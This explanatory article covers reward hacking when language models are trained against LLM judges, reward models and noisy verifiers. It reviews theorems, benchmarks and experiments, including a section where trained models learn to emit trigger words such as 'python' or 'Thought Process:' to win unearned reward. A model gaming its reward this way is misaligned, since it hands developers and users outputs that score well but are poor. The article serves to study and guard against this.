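As with the dangerous answers earlier, a random validation set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of these. If the running example's set contained one, its ρ would fall from 0.45 to about 0.42, a small change compared with the interval of 0.27 to 0.60. Best-of-N sampling finds such answers much more reliably. The last three columns show the expected quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above the average ordinary answer:

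| N | Chance of at least one fooling answer | r = 0.45, no fooling answers | r = 0.45, 1% fooling | r = 0.9, 1% fooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.13 | −0.85 | −0.44 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1.46 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

Without fooling answers, the judge's errors are independent noise, and even a weak judge keeps helping as N grows. The gain from choosing among N candidates is r times the expected maximum. With fooling answers, quality peaks at N = 9 for the weaker judge and at about N = 12 for the stronger one. At N = 1,000, both judges choose a fooling answer almost every time, and their correlation on ordinary answers makes no difference.

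RL can have the same problem without a large N. A run that samples 100,000 answers would include about 1,000 that get undeserved high rewards even if their share stayed at 1%, and each of those rewards makes similar answers more likely.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised for a smaller model's score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Later researchers also used one reward model as the "true" reward, but looked more closely at which properties of a judge make the decline likely.

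### What a correlation can guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives what a correlation measured before training can guarantee afterwards. In its terms, the judge's score is the proxy reward, the quality the developer wants is the true reward, and the starting model is the base policy. A proxy is r-correlated if its Pearson correlation with the true reward over the base policy's outputs is r, where r > 0. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower average true reward than the base policy.

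Their theorem gives a lower bound on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (judge gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Each gain is the trained model's average reward minus the base model's, in standard deviations of that reward over the base model's outputs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the trained model's outputs have moved from the base model's. It is calculated by dividing each output's probability under the trained model by its probability under the base model, subtracting 1, and averaging over the trained model's outputs. In the general version, an output is a situation an agent reaches and the action it takes there, which for a chatbot that gives one answer means a prompt and its answer.

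The proof has three steps:

1. Put both rewards on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the base model's outputs. Subtract r times the true reward from the judge's score. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).
2. When the outputs change, the average of any quantity can move by at most its standard deviation times √χ². This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.
3. The judge's gain is r times the true gain plus the change in the remainder. Assuming the largest possible change in the remainder gives the bound.

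The theorem requires every output of the trained model to have nonzero probability under the base model. It assumes nothing about the shape of the errors, so it still applies when some answers fool the judge. But r must be the exact correlation with the true reward over the base model's outputs, not a ρ against coarse, noisy labels on 100 answers from several models.

Best-of-N sampling shows how the required correlation grows with distance. If the judge's scores have no ties, χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). For answers to one prompt with normally distributed scores, the theorem guarantees an improvement only above these correlations:

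| N | Judge gain | √χ² | Lowest r with a guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | 0.99 |

With r = 0.45 and N = 4, the expected gain is 0.46 standard deviations if the noise is independent, but the guaranteed gain is only 0.04. With N = 5 or more, no gain is guaranteed. The judge may still help, because the bound is for the worst pattern of errors compatible with r.

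Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that correlation alone doesn't determine whether the bound is useful. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct one case in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never above zero, and another in which maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy.

The theorem suggests training on the judge's score minus a penalty of √χ² × √(1 − r²) × the standard deviation of the scores, so a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. The χ² penalty is much harsher than KL on outputs that were rare before training. If a model learned to write only the 1% of its answers that fool the judge, its KL divergence would be 4.6 and its χ² would be 99. If those answers had been 0.01% of its outputs, KL would only double to 9.2, but χ² would be 9,999.

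Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. In the language-model test, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The starting model had an average true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. These are medians of five runs, and the advantage of χ² over KL is small. The team chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer can estimate only by collecting new human ratings.

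### Errors with heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail completely if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then get an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model.

Suppose a model raises the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 1% and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is only 0.08. If the judge's errors are normally distributed, a one-in-a-million error is about 4.8 standard deviations, so the average score rises by 0.05 standard deviations. If the frequency of errors instead falls with the cube of their size, the error is about 114 standard deviations and the average score rises by 1.1. Under that second distribution, raising a one-in-a-billion output to 1% increases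 the average score by about 11.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15. True quality hardly changes in any of these cases, since 99% of the outputs are the same as before. The χ² divergence for the one-in-a-million output is much larger than the KL divergence, at about 100.

With light-tailed errors, by contrast, Kwa and colleagues show that the best policy's true quality can rise without limit as the developer loosens the KL penalty. The existing reward models they measured were consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that future rewards may differ. A judge limited to scores from 1 to 10 can't make arbitrarily large errors, but having a top score didn't prevent the decline in the best-of-N example.

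### How well accuracy predicts the result of training

The theory describes what could happen. Three studies compared measurements of reward models with what happened when developers used the models. They mostly measured accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a reward model picks the better answer.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, a reward model has to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones. They first tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated with the quality of the answers they chose (r = 0.87). The answers came from a fairly weak model because stronger models gave too many correct answers for the choice to matter.

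They then used 17 reward models to train one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with an RL method called PPO. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the trained model, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 |
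| Different lineage or different training prompts | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 |

Benchmark scores were useful for ruling out poor reward models but not for choosing among the good ones. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 at best-of-16 sampling, yet RL with it raised the language model's score by only 0.4 points. This reward model came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was trained differently afterwards. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should share the lineage of the model it trains.

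Across all 17 reward models, the published scores give r = 0.72 between benchmark score and result. Without the three deliberately poor models, r is −0.72. Both correlations depend on which reward models the team included, so neither describes reward models in general. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their results would not show a decline later in training.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why accuracy isn't enough. A reward model can rank every answer correctly but give almost the same score to all the answers that the model being trained is likely to produce. The paper proves that low variance in the scores for a prompt, which it calls reward variance, makes learning slow. The minimum time to reach a given improvement scales with the variance to the power of −1/3, so dividing the variance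 by eight doubles that time. Spearman's ρ can't detect low variance because it ignores the distances between scores. Those distances don't matter for best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

In their main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used a strong reward model as the true reward. They built five reward models from sets of training pairs in which between 0% and 100% of the pairs were on-policy, meaning Pythia had written the answers. A sixth reward model kept the true ranking but put the scores closer together.

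| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved Pythia more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. The correlation was higher, at 0.94, for an average of reward variance and overall accuracy. The paper doesn't state how many reward models these figures cover, but its Spearman correlations are consistent with the six models in the table.

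Much of the contrast comes from the sixth, artificial reward model. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers correlate at 0.999, so their results can't show which of the two matters. The experiment shows that an accurate reward model can be a poor training signal, but not that accuracy is usually uninformative. The last two columns may be more useful to a developer. The reward model that was best of the five on Pythia's own answers was the worst on other models' answers, so validating on another model's answers could lead a developer to choose the wrong reward model.

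High variance isn't enough either. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several language models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every one and produced the largest rise in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise to match because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. A judge may choose correctly for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. Training could then teach the model to add bullet points. *R-Align* uses Gemini-3-Pro to compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. Its fidelity score counts a choice only if both the choice and the reasons are right.

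A judge's agreement with human labels might not show how well it works as a training signal. The judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy on a set of human preferences, 74.7% and 74.1%, but RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Training Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-14B as the judge improved it, while training it with RRM-32B made it much worse, although the reward rose in both runs.

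Across all the judges, average performance after training correlated with accuracy at 0.37 and with the fidelity score at 0.95. The paper doesn't give the number of judges, but its description fits seven. If there were seven, Williams' test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference between the two correlations. Much of that difference comes from RRM-32B. For the other six judges, whose results the paper lists, the correlations are 0.81 with accuracy and 0.90 with the fidelity score.

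The following intervals use Fisher's transformation for Pearson's r:

| Study | Measure | Use | Reward models | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | benchmark score | best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| | benchmark score | RL | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| | the same, without three poor ones | RL | 14 | −0.72 | −0.91 to −0.31 |
| Razin and colleagues | accuracy on the model's own answers | RL | 6 | −0.28 | −0.89 to 0.69 |
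| | reward variance | RL | 6 | 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
| | variance and accuracy averaged | RL | 6 | 0.94 | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| Lai and colleagues | accuracy | RL | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| | fidelity score | RL | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| | accuracy, without RRM-32B | RL | 6 | 0.81 | 0.00 to 0.98 |
| | fidelity score, without RRM-32B | RL | 6 | 0.90 | 0.31 to 0.99 |

Only the first correlation is precise, and it concerns best-of-N sampling. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the reward models as a random sample, when many came from the same few base models and datasets and the researchers deliberately made some of them bad. The fidelity score looks promising, but four of the seven judges came from the team's own training experiments, and two of those four were trained to give better reasons.

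### Errors that a model can and cannot exploit

Another group of studies measured how training responds to errors of a known kind. Most concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program or model called a verifier marks each answer right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 of these studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its rate.

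If errors depend only on whether the answer is right, the expected reward is

false-positive rate + J × (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one)

where J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate. The first term is the same for every answer, so subtracting the group's average removes it and J scales the remaining signal. Unlike a correlation, J doesn't depend on how common right answers are. The earlier judge of dangerous answers, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, had a ρ of 0.85 on a balanced set and 0.36 when 1% of answers were dangerous. Its J is 0.85 in both cases.

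*Rate or Fate?* (2026) investigates whether such noise changes only how fast a model learns or also its final accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, its theory predicts that the model learns at a speed proportional to J when J is positive, does not learn when J is 0, and collapses when J is negative. Its experiments on programming tasks broadly agreed. Within a fixed training run, noise also lowered accuracy from 20.8 with an error-free verifier to 16.0 at J = 0.3 when most errors were false negatives, and to 14.6 at the same J when most were false positives.

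Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and tested it on 90 others. They reversed every test result in a share of the groups, chosen at random each time. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without noise. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. With 30% reversed, the score was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

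Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise because it only changes the sign of the group's advantages. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage keeps its direction and is multiplied by 1 − 2p, which is 0.6 when p is 20%. Errors in individual answers also mix up the order within a group. When 10% of answers had reversed results, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs.

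When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model as verifier, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter model. These were single runs, and the two verifiers differed in both the number and kind of errors they made.

Tolerance for reward errors also depends on the model being trained. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of questions.

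*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the optimistic results. It argues that one influential dataset of supposedly wrong labels contained many correct ones, and that randomly reversing labels is a poor model of real verifiers, which usually repeat the same mistakes. In its experiments, training only on labels confirmed to be wrong led to accuracy on the mathematics test 9 points lower than training on correct labels. The objection about repeated mistakes applies especially to LLM judges, whose biases persist from one answer to the next.

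The worst results come from false positives that a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". After training, 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% after training with a sound verifier. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause such damage. The harm depended on how much reward the trigger added and how often the untrained model already used it.

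The same thing happens with real LLM judges. One gave high rewards to phrases that usually introduce careful reasoning, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A false-positive rate of 1% barely lowers J, so the formula for random errors would predict almost normal learning in the best-of-N example. That prediction fails if the model can learn to produce the wrong answers the judge accepts.

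A judge's error rates can also change during training. In another study in the review, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If it accepted 90% of right answers from both models, its J would be 0.58 for the weak model and 0.07 for the strong one.

### Evidence to collect instead of a threshold

No single correlation is a defensible minimum for training. The guarantee by Laidlaw and colleagues requires a correlation of 0.42 for the best of four answers and 0.99 for the best of 1,000. Judges with independent errors can be useful far below those values, while a judge with an exploitable error can fail at 0.9. Instead of a threshold, a developer can use three kinds of evidence.

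**Correlation within prompts.** The developer takes several answers to each prompt from the model they are about to train, and calculates the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels among answers to the same prompt. They should also report how much the scores vary within prompts and how often the judge gives every answer to a prompt the same score. If the within-prompt correlation is close to zero, there is little reason to start training.

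**Quality at high scores.** A random sample contains few of the answers that training will favour. The developer can find them by running best-of-N sampling and asking people to rate the winners, mixed with random answers to the same prompts so that raters don't know which is which. In the example where 1% of answers fool the judge, 63% of best-of-100 winners do. Rating the winners for five prompts would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one such answer, compared with 63% for rating 100 random answers. This check needs 500 judge scores but only a few human ratings. It can't find judge-fooling answers that the model almost never produces before training.

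During training, the developer also needs people to rate the model's new outputs. If people rate one old and one new answer to each of 100 prompts, and the two ratings are unrelated, the standard error of the change in quality is about 0.14 standard deviations. A comparison of this size would detect a change of 0.4 standard deviations about 80% of the time. If the judge's average score rises by a full standard deviation while the average human rating stays level, the developer should stop training and examine the highest-scoring answers.

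A new correlation on these outputs is harder to interpret because training often makes answers more alike, which by itself lowers a correlation. The average difference between the judge's scores and the human ratings is a clearer warning, since it grows when the model learns to exploit the judge. The developer should repeat the check whenever the model has moved substantially further from its starting point and after any change to the judge's instructions.
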